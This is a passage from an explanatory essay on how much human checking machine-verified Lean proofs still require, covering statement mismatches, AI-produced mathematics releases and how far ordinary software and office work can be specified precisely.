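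People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. By Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post gives a plausible Lean version that is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because Lean would never accept a proof of that version. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of a theorem the mathematicians didn't intend.

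Reading the statements can take far less time than reading the proofs. For an earlier OpenAI release, in August, a reader had to check 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. If each statement or page took an expert an hour, the work would fall from 249 hours to 12.

Sometimes the statement a person must check is itself long. Axiom Math, a startup, used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. To be sure the statement is right, a person would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have done so. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

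Readers also need to know which claim the computer checked. For about 38 of the 290 October results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of spaces. A single counterexample would disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. But the papers also make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out.

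Even this small amount of human work can fall behind. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the October release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, mathematicians had still not systematically checked many of them, though the blog's author had no reason to expect them to fail.

### How much work can people specify exactly?

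Machine-checked proof can work for ordinary software when people can state exactly what a program must do, for example that the total charged equals the prices of the items minus any refunds, or that no customer can open another customer's invoice. A proof of either rule would cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include.

Writing such a rule takes time, so it moves some work from reviewing to instructing. If a team spends 20 hours stating a rule precisely and saves half an hour on each later review, it recovers the time after 40 changes. That makes the rule worth writing for a payment system that changes every week, but not for a program used only once. Faster checking may also lead people to order more changes, as in the earlier model of demand, and each new feature may need its own rules.

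Other requirements are hard to state exactly. Wang and colleagues list ten things that reviewers of scientific papers judge. Only one, whether the paper reports everything it should, can be checked fairly reliably at the time of review. Evidence on technical correctness, ethics and three other criteria is limited. For the remaining four, which include originality and importance, reviewers have no reliable standard when they decide.

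Much office work has the same mixture. A computer can confirm that the figures in a report add up and that a contract uses its defined terms consistently, but not that the report answers the client's question or that the contract is a good deal. Nobody seems to have measured what share of ordinary work people could specify precisely enough for a machine to do all the checking.

Often people have not yet decided what they want. An agent building a checkout can prove that its code applies the shop's discount rules correctly, but someone at the shop still has to decide whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.
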